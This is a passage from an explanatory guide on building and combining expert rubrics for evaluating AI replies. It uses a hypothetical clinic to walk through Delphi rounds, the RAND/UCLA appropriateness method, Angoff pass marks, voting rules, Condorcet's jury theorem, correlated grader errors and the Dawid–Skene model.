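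That is good evidence that few of the criteria are wrong or irrelevant, but weak evidence that another expert would have written the same rubric, because agreeing that a criterion is valid is much easier than thinking of it. Suppose the family doctor and the pharmacist each write ten criteria for the ibuprofen reply and have only four in common. Each might still endorse all ten of the other's criteria. The endorsement rate would then be 100%, even though 60% of each list is missing from the other.

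An expert who marks criteria one by one also does not judge what the rubric leaves out. Endorsing a criterion does not mean that she would fail a response for missing it, or give the criterion the same weight.

The endorsement rate looks lower for whole rubrics than for single criteria. With 17 criteria per task, the reviewer would endorse every criterion in only 0.939¹⁷ = 34% of rubrics if objections fell at random. Objections probably cluster in the weaker rubrics, so the real share is likely higher, but many tasks must still contain a criterion that a qualified expert rejected.

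Experts who endorse a criterion may still apply it differently. When two experts used the finished *PRBench* criteria to grade AI responses to 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.589, much lower than a reader might expect from the 93.9% figure.

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing whether separate authors want the same things. They collected criteria from software maintainers independently and checked how many of them the AI-drafted rubrics contained. Across 21 documentation tasks, the rubrics contained an average of 89.2% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by importance, so they missed roughly a tenth of what the maintainers cared about. The study didn't compare the maintainers with each other or count extra criteria that they would not have wanted. The clinic can measure agreement between experts in its own first step by recording how much the three independent lists overlap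 before anyone merges them.

### Delphi rounds

Delphi is an anonymous discussion by questionnaire. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who developed it at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, and never met to discuss them. Between rounds, the researchers passed on facts and considerations the experts had raised, without saying who had raised them. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the largest estimate was about twice the smallest.

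To write criteria this way, the clinic would ask perhaps 20 clinicians to propose requirements, merge the proposals into one list, and send it back for them to rate. In the next round, each clinician would see how the group rated every item, read the reasons given, and rate again. The reasons are anonymous, so a junior pharmacist's argument is more likely to persuade the group than if everyone knew which comments came from the senior consultant.

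The organisers have to decide when to stop. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 70 had specified the number of rounds. Consensus played a part in the decision to stop in only 23. The most common definition of consensus was a percentage of participants in agreement, with a median threshold of 75%, but more than a quarter of the studies that set out to assess consensus never defined it. If a team chooses the threshold after seeing the ratings, it can pick one that almost any set of ratings would meet.

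Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in a chapter on Delphi experiments, proposed ending the rounds when opinions stop changing, whether or not participants agree. They added up how much the number of answers in each category changed between two successive rounds, halved the total, and divided it by the number of participants. They treated opinion as stable if the result was below 15%.

Suppose 20 clinicians consider the requirement that every reply state that it comes from an AI system and not from a health professional.

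| Round | Essential | Optional | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The differences of 1, 1 and 0 add up to 2. Half of that is 1, which is 5% of 20, so the clinic can stop. Under a 75% consensus rule it would carry on, and the eight clinicians who oppose the requirement would keep facing the same question until some gave in or stopped replying. A stability rule suits contested criteria better because the process can end with a settled split.

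### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a method in the 1980s for judging when a medical procedure is worth doing. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) set out the rules in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*. Panellists, often nine of them, rate a procedure for a precisely described kind of patient on a scale from 1 to 9. A 9 means the expected benefits greatly outweigh the expected harms, a 1 means the reverse, and a 5 means the two are about equal or the panellist can't say. The panellists first rate alone, then meet, see the spread of ratings beside their own, discuss the differences, and rate again. The moderator does not push them towards consensus.

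A panel of nine disagrees if at least three panellists rate from 1 to 3 and at least three rate from 7 to 9. It agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the three-point band (1–3, 4–6 or 7–9) that contains the median. Some results meet neither definition. If the panel does not disagree, a procedure is appropriate when the median is 7 or above and inappropriate when it is 3 or below. Every other procedure is uncertain.

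The clinic can use the same arithmetic for criteria, with 9 meaning a criterion certainly belongs in the rubric. These ratings are an invented example of one panel's scores after its discussion.

| Proposed criterion | Nine ratings, lowest first | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about the kidneys | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Include |
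| Lists paracetamol's side effects | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Uncertain, with agreement |
| States that it is an AI and not a professional | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Uncertain, with disagreement |

The panel agrees that the paracetamol criterion is of middling value, so the clinic can make it optional. The AI statement has a median rating of 7, which is high enough for inclusion, and it would also win a majority vote by five to four if ratings of 7 or more counted as votes to keep it. But the disagreement rule keeps it out of the rubric because three panellists think it does more harm than good.

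The rule has a sharp edge. If the panellist who gave a 3 had given a 4, only two ratings would fall in the lowest band, there would be no disagreement, and the criterion would go in. The manual also offers a smoother test, which works for panels of any size. It compares the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles with a limit:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the percentiles' midpoint from 5)

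If those percentiles are the third-lowest and third-highest ratings, 3 and 8, they are 5 points apart and their midpoint is 5.5. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.1, so the ratings count as disagreement under this test too. The limit is higher for ratings near one end of the scale, where a wide spread is less likely to mean that the panel has split into opposing groups.

Even with a careful procedure, the result can depend on who is on the panel. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) had three panels rate the same patient descriptions. Agreement between the panels (kappa) on overuse was 0.52 for heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy. Agreement on underuse of the heart procedures was higher, at 0.83.

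The method's main advantage over a vote to keep or delete is that it can also mark a criterion as contested, so the medical director can see which criteria are in dispute.

### Setting a pass mark with the Angoff method

Experts who agree on the criteria may still disagree about how many a reply has to meet. The psychologist William Angoff described a way to combine such opinions in a 1971 chapter, *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*. Each judge pictures a "minimally acceptable person", a candidate who only just deserves to pass, and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of these probabilities is that judge's pass mark, and the average of the judges' pass marks is the pass mark for the test.

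The clinic's equivalent of a borderline candidate is a borderline reply, one that is barely good enough to send. Each expert imagines 100 such replies and estimates what share would meet each criterion.

| Criterion | Family doctor | Pharmacist | Emergency physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the drug facts correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Warns about the kidneys | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Names symptoms that need urgent care | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
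| Suggests paracetamol | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Says when to seek advice | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total | 3.90 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The average is 3.97 out of 5, so the pass mark is about 79%. Judges usually discuss and revise their estimates, and in many modern versions they also see how real candidates did.

The totals here are almost identical, and the usual measure of uncertainty, the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of judges, is only 0.03. Yet the pharmacist would rarely accept a reply that omits the kidney warning but would accept half of those that don't mention urgent symptoms, while the emergency physician's priorities are the reverse. A pass mark can therefore be precise even when the judges' standards are incompatible, so the clinic should look at the rows as well as the totals.

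The method also depends on the judges knowing clearly what a borderline reply looks like. Teachers have years of experience with borderline pupils, but few clinicians have that experience with AI replies, so they should read some borderline replies before estimating anything. Setting a pass mark also can't settle whether a criterion belongs in the rubric, because the judges start from a fixed list.

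### When a criterion stays contested

The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about the criterion that a reply must identify itself as coming from an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues point out that an AI system acts unethically and illegally if it offers diagnosis or therapy without a licence, and saying plainly that it is an AI helps to prevent misunderstanding. But they also note that a stock disclaimer followed by a refusal can leave a distressed person feeling dismissed, or without help in a crisis. The clinic has at least seven ways to proceed.

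The clinic can drop the criterion. This is quick, and it happens automatically whenever a vote falls short. But it gives opponents of the requirement the result they wanted, because a system that never identifies itself as an AI can now pass. If the clinic also discards the record of the vote, readers of the results won't know that some experts considered such replies unacceptable.

Another way is to keep only the criteria that everyone accepts, though this makes the test less demanding. For example, people who want an explicit disclaimer and people who don't would presumably both fail a reply in which the AI poses as a doctor. Mock and colleagues include such a criterion, which prohibits misrepresenting clinical authority.

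HealthBench results give some idea of how much easier a test can be when it includes only criteria that experts agree on. OpenAI publishes results on a part of the benchmark called HealthBench Consensus, which it labels in a chart as validated by two or more physicians. Seven older OpenAI models scored between 32% and 60% on the whole of HealthBench and between 83% and 93% on the consensus part, so the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 28 points to 10. The consensus criteria may be easier for reasons other than agreement, but a clinic that tests only what all its experts accept should expect most systems to get high and similar scores.

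The clinic can also make the criterion conditional: "If the reply suggests a diagnosis or a change in medication, it states that it comes from an AI and not a health professional." Liu and colleagues use conditional criteria and leave them out of the score when the condition isn't met. This works if the experts were thinking of different kinds of reply, but not if the condition is vague. One category of legal criteria in *PRBench* covers disclaimers "where necessary", and a criterion worded that way would leave graders to argue about what is necessary. Graders also have to decide whether the condition is met before they can judge whether the reply meets the requirement, and Mock and colleagues' clinicians disagreed about that first decision. If the condition is rarely met, there will be few replies on which to test the requirement.

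Experts sometimes disagree because they imagine different products, and the remedy is to describe the product to them. If the clinic tells its graders that a banner saying "You are talking to an AI" stays on the patient's screen, some may no longer want every reply to include that statement. The test result then applies only to that product, so the clinic has to test again if it later sends the same replies by text message, without the banner.

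Information about the user can also change a system's replies. When Mock and colleagues told chatbots that the user was a teenager, the chatbots' failure rate on the criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, although the same prompt also instructed them to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. The system should therefore get the same information in the test as it will have in use. Criteria rarely cover whether a reply fits the user's circumstances. Only 27 of the 2,331 medical criteria and checkpoints classified in *InclusionMed* concern adapting to the patient's context and resources.

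A rubric can accept several answers. In *PRBench*, a response can meet one liquidity criterion with any two of six tactics for timing payments. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that work with patient records, has an AI model draft the criteria and instructs it to make them check the reasoning, not the conclusion, when a claim is debatable. Checking the reasoning suits experts who favour different routes to the same goal, such as two reasonable painkillers. However, reasoning takes graders more effort to check than a named drug, and a persuasive argument for a bad choice may pass.

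A criterion that accepts either of two replies doesn't work when experts disagree about whether something is essential or unnecessary. For example, if a criterion accepts either a statement about being an AI or a recommendation to see a professional, the AI disclaimer becomes optional, which is all that opponents of mandatory disclaimers asked for.

A named person can hear the arguments, choose a criterion, and record the dissent. The medical director might write: "Replies must state that they come from an AI. Five of nine panellists supported this, three opposed it because stock disclaimers put distressed patients off, and one was undecided. Review in six months." The graders then apply the rule whether or not they agree with it. However, the standard is now one person's, and a grader who objects may apply it half-heartedly. The director also can't override the law. California's Assembly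 Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to disclose when AI has written a message to a patient about clinical matters and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

Finally, the clinic can report a separate verdict for each standard. Of 200 sample replies, perhaps 180 pass if disclaimers are optional and 60 pass if they are mandatory. This option preserves the most information, and it is similar to Jafari and colleagues' recommendation that developers preserve expert disagreement instead of averaging it away. It is the natural choice for an organisation that tests systems for many customers with different policies. But somebody still has to decide whether the clinic uses the system. The number of reports also grows quickly, because five independent disputes with two sides each produce 32 combinations.

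For a single clinic, a ruling with recorded dissent is usually the best default, because an acceptance test has to end in a decision and someone can challenge a written ruling later. The clinic should try context and conditions first, since they sometimes show that the experts had different cases in mind. Dropping the criterion makes sense when the panel agrees that it matters little, but is a poor choice when a third of the panel considers it essential and another third considers it harmful.

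### Separate criteria or a holistic judgement

A rubric that every expert considers complete can still fail to capture what makes the work good. Mazeika and colleagues dropped the project rubrics they first tried for the Remote Labor Index because outputs could satisfy the items and still fall short professionally, particularly in design and other work whose quality is hard to specify.

Such failures have two possible explanations. A criterion may be missing, as when a kitchen plan has every appliance on the list but the fridge door hits the wall. The author can add a criterion about door clearance, but the next plan will probably have some other fault that nobody foresaw. The fault may also lie in how the parts fit together. A logo can have the right colours, a legible name and the correct file format and still look amateurish. An author who adds the criterion "looks professional" to cover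 this has put a holistic judgement back into the rubric.

The usual objection to a holistic verdict is that a developer who learns only that a project failed doesn't know what to fix. Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by requiring a written justification for each verdict. They sorted the justifications from roughly 400 evaluations by type of failure, and one output could have several types.

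| Kind of failure | Share of AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The last three kinds give a developer something to work on. The largest, poor quality, gives the least guidance, although individual justifications were more specific, mentioning robotic voice-overs and childlike drawings. The shares may also be too low, because a grader who finds a corrupted file has no need to look for other problems.

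Written reasons also make disagreements hard to interpret, because graders may not mention everything they noticed. Suppose one grader rejects a video because the voice-over sounds robotic, and another accepts it without mentioning the voice. The second grader may not have noticed the problem, or may have noticed and not minded. If both had been required to mark a criterion such as "the voice-over sounds natural", the researcher would have the second grader's opinion of the voice without having to go back and ask.

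Rubrics therefore work best where experts can say in advance what they need, as with drug facts, legal deadlines and safety warnings, while holistic judgement works better where they recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. Holistic judgement also gives providers little guidance beforehand. A company that loses a contract can check whether its output broke a published requirement, but it can't easily contest a verdict that a reasonable client would have been disappointed.

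The clinic can use both and check each against the other. After the graders have checked the criteria for 100 replies, different graders read the same replies and decide only whether they would send them. The second group is separate because a grader who has just ticked every box is likely to feel that the reply deserves to pass. Suppose 12 replies meet every criterion but the second group would not send them. If the written reason for seven of them is that the main advice is buried under warnings, the rubric needs a criterion about putting the advice first. If the other five have nothing in common, no new criterion is likely to catch replies like them. If a reply fails a criterion but everyone would send it, the criterion may be stricter than the experts' own practice.

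## Combining several experts' verdicts on one output

Once the rubric is final, the clinic has to combine the three verdicts on each criterion into one. Counting votes corrects mistakes the experts make independently, but it does much less to correct mistakes they share, and it can't settle disagreements about what the standard should be.

### Voting, averaging and vetoes

Majority vote treats all graders alike and gives acceptance and rejection equal weight. A clinic that considers one kind of error worse than the other can choose a rule that favors acceptance or rejection. Under unanimity, an output passes only if every grader accepts it. A veto lets one named grader block an output, for example the pharmacist when a reply mentions a drug. The most lenient rule passes an output if any grader accepts it.

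Suppose each of three graders accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 10% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Majority, with a veto for the pharmacist | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Any one acceptance | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Majority vote makes both errors rarer than with a single grader. The other rules make one error rarer still but the other more common, so the choice depends on how much harm each error does. The veto seems a poor choice here because the pharmacist is no better than her colleagues. If she accepted only 5% of bad answers, her veto would cut false acceptances from 5.6% under majority vote to 1.8%.

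When graders give scores, the clinic can take the mean or the median. If the scores are 7, 7 and 2 and the pass mark is 6, the answer fails on the mean (5.3) but passes on the median (7). With an odd number of graders, the median reaches the pass mark exactly when most of the scores do, so it gives the same decision as a majority vote. An extreme score affects the mean more than the median. That is useful if the grader who gave the 2 saw a danger that the others missed, and harmful if that grader is simply harsh.

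The rule for combining scores can change the verdict on a single output without changing a ranking. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, scored 4,134 chatbot responses from 0 to 3 for how far reassurance had displaced the practical help the user wanted. They counted a response as displaced if its two graders' scores averaged at least 2. They also tried using only the lower score, so that both graders had to give at least 2, and only the higher score, so that one grader was enough. The ranking of the 18 models was the same under all three rules, but a response with scores of 1 and 2 counts as displaced only under the higher-score rule.

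### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Applied to graders, it runs as follows:

1. There are two possible verdicts, and one of them is correct regardless of how the graders vote.
2. Every grader has the same probability of being correct, and it is above one half.
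3. Whether one grader is correct is independent of whether the others are.
4. The majority of an odd number of graders is therefore more likely to be correct the more graders there are, and the probability approaches 1.

Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five graders the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with seven, 96.7%. Going from three graders to five therefore adds 4.6 percentage points, while going from five to seven adds 2.5.

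Graders in a real panel are rarely equally good, and a weak grader can make the majority worse. If one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time. The clinic would do better to ask the strong grader alone, if it knew which grader that was.

### Shared and predictable errors

Graders who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford entry lists shared evidence, shared training and shared working conditions among the common causes that make votes correlate. Hiding the graders' verdicts from each other removes one source of correlation but leaves these three in place.

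A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of graders. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation of *r*, then:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here each verdict counts as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A correlation of 0 means you can't use one grader's mistakes to predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means they always err together. The average of *n* correlated verdicts varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent ones.

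| Correlation of errors | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

Three graders with a correlation of 0.1 between them provide more information than nine with a correlation of 0.5. The clinic may therefore gain more by recruiting a pharmacist who trained elsewhere than by adding several of the first pharmacist's colleagues.

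Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine AI graders from seven developers. The graders had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their labels for 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority label from 100 people for each pair. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that if their errors were independent, a unanimous label would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

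Human panels did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This estimate is probably too high, because the reference standard was their own majority answer. A mistake that most of the 100 people made would count as the right answer. The clinic faces the same problem when it measures its graders against their own consensus. To measure shared errors, it needs some answers with known faults, such as a wrong dose inserted on purpose.

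The effective number also doesn't show that extra votes can make the majority verdict less accurate on some outputs. Errors correlate partly because some outputs are misleading, and graders may be right less than half the time on those. If each grader is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%.

Suppose each grader is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the answers and 40% of the time on the other fifth, which are misleading. These might be fluent replies that leave out a rare drug interaction. Each grader is still right 80% of the time overall, as in the example for Condorcet's theorem.

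| Graders | Right on ordinary answers | Right on misleading answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 85.3% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In this example, the majority verdict is most reliable with five graders, and an enormous panel is no more reliable than one grader. The graders' errors correlate at 0.25, so the effective number of independent graders keeps rising towards 4 as the panel grows, even though the majority verdict becomes less reliable beyond five. The effective number measures how stable the average verdict is, not how often the majority is right.

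Jury theorems assume that votes are independent and voters are competent. Each premise is plausible on its own, but the two are rarely plausible together, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem affects nearly all realistic uses of the theorems. Votes look independent only when their common causes are held fixed, including what the evidence happens to suggest. But once those are fixed, some cases are bound to be misleading, and voters are not competent in those cases. Before the clinic pays for more graders, it should find the misleading answers and change how people grade them, for example by supplying an up-to-date interaction table.

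### When there is no correct verdict

Condorcet's first premise fails if nothing makes one verdict correct. Suppose 60% of clinicians think that every reply must state that it comes from an AI system, and 40% think that it need not. A panel of 101 clinicians chosen at random would reject a reply without the statement about 98% of the time. The panel's verdict is a very reliable measure of which view is more popular among clinicians, but even a panel of a thousand could not establish which view is better.

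Sometimes there seems to be no correct verdict only because the question is ambiguous. The Stanford entry makes this point about elections, where voters may be judging who best serves the public or who best satisfies people's preferences. "Would you send this reply?" is similarly ambiguous. One doctor may take it to mean that the reply is safe enough, and another that it is as good as what he would have written.

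A ruling can also create a correct answer. If the medical director decides before grading that every reply must identify itself as coming from an AI system, graders only have to check whether it does. Some may overlook the statement in a long reply, but a majority vote corrects such slips well. The theorem requires only that the correct answer exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it, so the answer can come from a convention or from a fact of nature.

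### What averaging gains

The clinic can use the earlier formula for the ICC of an average, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), to calculate how much reliability it gains by averaging scores. The formula is named after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it separately in 1910. The three psychiatrists who graded AI replies about mental health had a single-grader reliability of 0.269 across all eight qualities. Averaging their three scores raises this to 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. Five graders would reach 0.648 and eight would reach 0.746. It would take nine to pass 0.75, which Koo and Li call good, and 25 to pass 0.90.

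In the Spearman–Brown formula, *r* is the correlation between graders' scores. It is high when graders notice the same real differences in quality, so a high value is good. In the formula for the effective number, *r* is the correlation between graders' errors, so a high value is bad. Shared mistakes raise both correlations, so if the average of nine graders' scores has a reliability of 0.77, part of that figure may come from a habit the graders share.

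Averaging also doesn't settle disagreements about standards. Suppose family doctors give reply X an 8 because it is short and calm, while emergency physicians give it a 3 because it lists no alarming symptoms. Reply Y lists them, and gets a 5 from the family doctors and a 7 from the emergency physicians.

| Panel of nine | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Six family doctors, three emergency physicians | 6.3 | 5.7 |
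| Three family doctors, six emergency physicians | 4.7 | 6.3 |

With a pass mark of 6, the first panel accepts only X and the second accepts only Y. The decision depends on how many people the clinic invited from each specialty, and whoever sent the invitations may not have realized they were choosing between standards. The clinic should therefore look at the scores by specialty before averaging them.

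### The Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote and averaging give every grader equal weight. The clinic could combine verdicts more accurately if it knew how often each grader errs. Two figures describe the accuracy of a grader who accepts or rejects outputs. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that the grader rejects.

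Suppose 30% of the system's answers are acceptable. One grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, and two others have 0.6 for both. The strong grader rejects an answer, and the two weak ones accept it. The clinic multiplies the base rate by the probability of each verdict, once on the assumption that the answer is acceptable and once on the assumption that it is not:

acceptable: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0108

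unacceptable: 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1008

The probability that the answer is acceptable is 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.1008), or about 0.10, even though the majority accepted it. The low base rate contributes, but even if half of all answers were acceptable, the probability would be only 0.20. With the 30% base rate, eight weak graders would all have to accept the answer to outweigh the strong grader's rejection. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a similar example with three graders, in which the majority's label has a probability of only 0.11.

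The clinic usually doesn't know these error rates, because it has no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate them from the verdicts alone. They were working on patient records, where the "true" response to a question may never become available. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for how bored or engaged the people in them look, describes the procedure in four steps:

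1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from the labels that people gave it.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each person's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, this time taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, for example when the estimates barely change.

Suppose the clinic's three graders judge 100 answers, and the majority accepts half of them.

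| Who disagrees with the other two | Answers the majority accepts | Answers the majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 |
| Family doctor | 5 | 5 |
| Pharmacist | 5 | 5 |
| Emergency physician | 10 | 10 |

The clinic starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct. By that standard, the family doctor and the pharmacist each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 45/50, or 0.90, and the emergency physician has 40/50, or 0.80, for both. The clinic then applies the multiplication above to every answer, which distinguishes between answers that majority vote would treat alike. An answer that only the emergency physician accepts has a 5% probability of being acceptable. If only the family doctor accepts it, the probability is 20%, because one of the two rejections comes from the emergency physician, who is less reliable.

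These probabilities replace the majority verdicts in the next round. An answer with a 20% probability of being acceptable counts as one fifth of an acceptable answer and four fifths of an unacceptable one. The graders' estimated accuracy falls slightly and eventually settles at about 0.89 for the family doctor and the pharmacist and 0.76 for the emergency physician. The two probabilities are then about 5% and 24%.

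With three graders, the model's verdict always matches the majority in this example, because no grader is accurate enough to outweigh the other two. The model still shows the clinic which splits are close, where a fourth opinion would be most useful.

The model can also use a biased grader. A doctor who rejects nearly everything provides little information when he rejects an answer, but a lot when he accepts one. A grader who accepts 90% of answers regardless of their quality has no effect on the result. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, even a grader who is always wrong would be as informative as one who is always right, although the model can't identify the correct verdicts if too many graders are like that.

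The clinic needs at least three graders to estimate error rates from accept-or-reject verdicts. There are two error rates for each grader plus the base rate, which makes seven unknowns with three graders. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data contain seven independent figures. With two graders, there would be five unknowns but only three independent figures. The clinic also needs enough outputs, since error rates estimated from a dozen answers are hardly better than guesses.

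*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), a paper on estimating such models, identifies their key assumption as the independence of graders' answers given the true label. If two graders tend to make the same mistakes, the model treats their agreement as evidence that both are right, raises their estimated accuracy, and gives their answers more weight in the next round. In Kohli's tests on AI graders, the model got 70.7% of the first set of sentence pairs right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority. On another dataset, it got 89.5% right, compared with 88.7% for the majority.

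An extension called GLAD allows for outputs that are harder to judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that a grader is correct:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

A grader with an ability of 2 is right 90% of the time on an output with an easiness of 1.1, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. A lone dissent on a hard output is therefore weaker evidence of the dissenter's general reliability than one on an easy output.

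Neither version distinguishes a mistake from a different standard. The model estimated the emergency physician's accuracy at 0.76 solely because she disagreed with the other two more often than they disagreed with each other. Suppose the ten answers that she alone rejected all failed to mention symptoms that call for urgent care. The model gives each answer a 95% probability of being acceptable. If the medical director would have sided with her, all ten are false acceptances, and the model has given her votes less weight because she kept applying the standard.

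The model would give even less weight to the psychiatrist who gave 92% of replies a 2 for boundaries. Another 2 from her would count as almost no evidence, whether or not her reading of the scale was right. The clinic should therefore read a frequent dissenter's reasons before using the model to discount her ratings. It is also safer to run the model on a narrow criterion, such as whether the reply names the symptoms, than on a holistic judgement, where experts are more likely to apply different standards.

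### Voting or discussion

The clinic can ask the graders to discuss their verdicts instead of calculating a combined one. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two approaches on photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and doctors grade the damage on a five-point scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. Three retina specialists first graded the photographs alone, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

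The specialists' consensus served as the reference standard for 1,813 photographs. It found moderate or worse disease in 210 of them.

| Verdict before discussion | Share of the 210 cases detected |
|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% |
| Single general ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

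Voting therefore helped both groups, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 cases. It wrongly reported moderate or worse disease in only 10 of the other 1,603 photographs. Across the whole scale, discussion changed the majority's grade for 113 photographs and made it more severe for 97 of them.

More votes did not make up for the lack of discussion. When Krause and colleagues combined the verdicts of all six doctors, the majority missed 32 cases, seven more than the specialists alone.

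The type of error explains much of this. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 39, the dispute was over whether a mark was real damage or an artifact such as dust on the lens. A doctor who notices a spot that the other two overlooked can point it out in a discussion, so that they can check it for themselves, but would be outvoted if the three only voted.

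However, the comparison is biased in favour of discussion, because the outcome of the discussion was the reference standard and so was correct by definition. No separate examination of the patients showed whether the consensus was right. The specialists also revisited only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so if all three had missed the same bulge, the eye would be recorded as healthy in the reference standard.

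Some of the benefit came from better criteria. The specialists found that the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and many of their initial disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. They might have gained much of this benefit by discussing a small set of photographs first and then voting on the rest.

Discussion also makes graders less independent, so a unanimous verdict after a discussion is weaker evidence than three independent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that discussion usually helps, because each person ends up with more evidence, but warns that groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. If the emergency physician gives in because the family doctor is senior, the clinic loses its only record that their standards differed. Graders should therefore record their verdicts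 before they talk, and the clinic should keep these along with the verdicts they reach afterwards.

Recent evaluations of AI systems limit discussion to save time. Ariel and Laban discussed only responses on which their scores differed by at least two points out of three, and averaged the rest. This rule catches the largest disagreements but can miss smaller ones that matter, such as scores of 1 and 2, which fall on opposite sides of their cut-off. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, used a rule that suits an acceptance test better. Their AI grader assessed physics research by AI agents in two passes, and a further ruling followed only if a remaining disagreement could change the score, the overall result or the validity of the attempt.

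The clinic could combine the two approaches by having the graders discuss every answer on which a changed verdict could reverse the decision, plus a random sample of unanimous ones to look for shared mistakes. The graders can vote again if a discussion reveals an overlooked fact, but if they disagree about standards, the question should go to the medical director.

### Weighting graders by past performance

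Whereas the Dawid–Skene model infers experts' reliability from their agreement, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests reliability directly. In his "classical model", as Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, experts answer calibration questions with known answers alongside the questions of real interest. Their performance on the calibration questions determines how much weight their other answers get.

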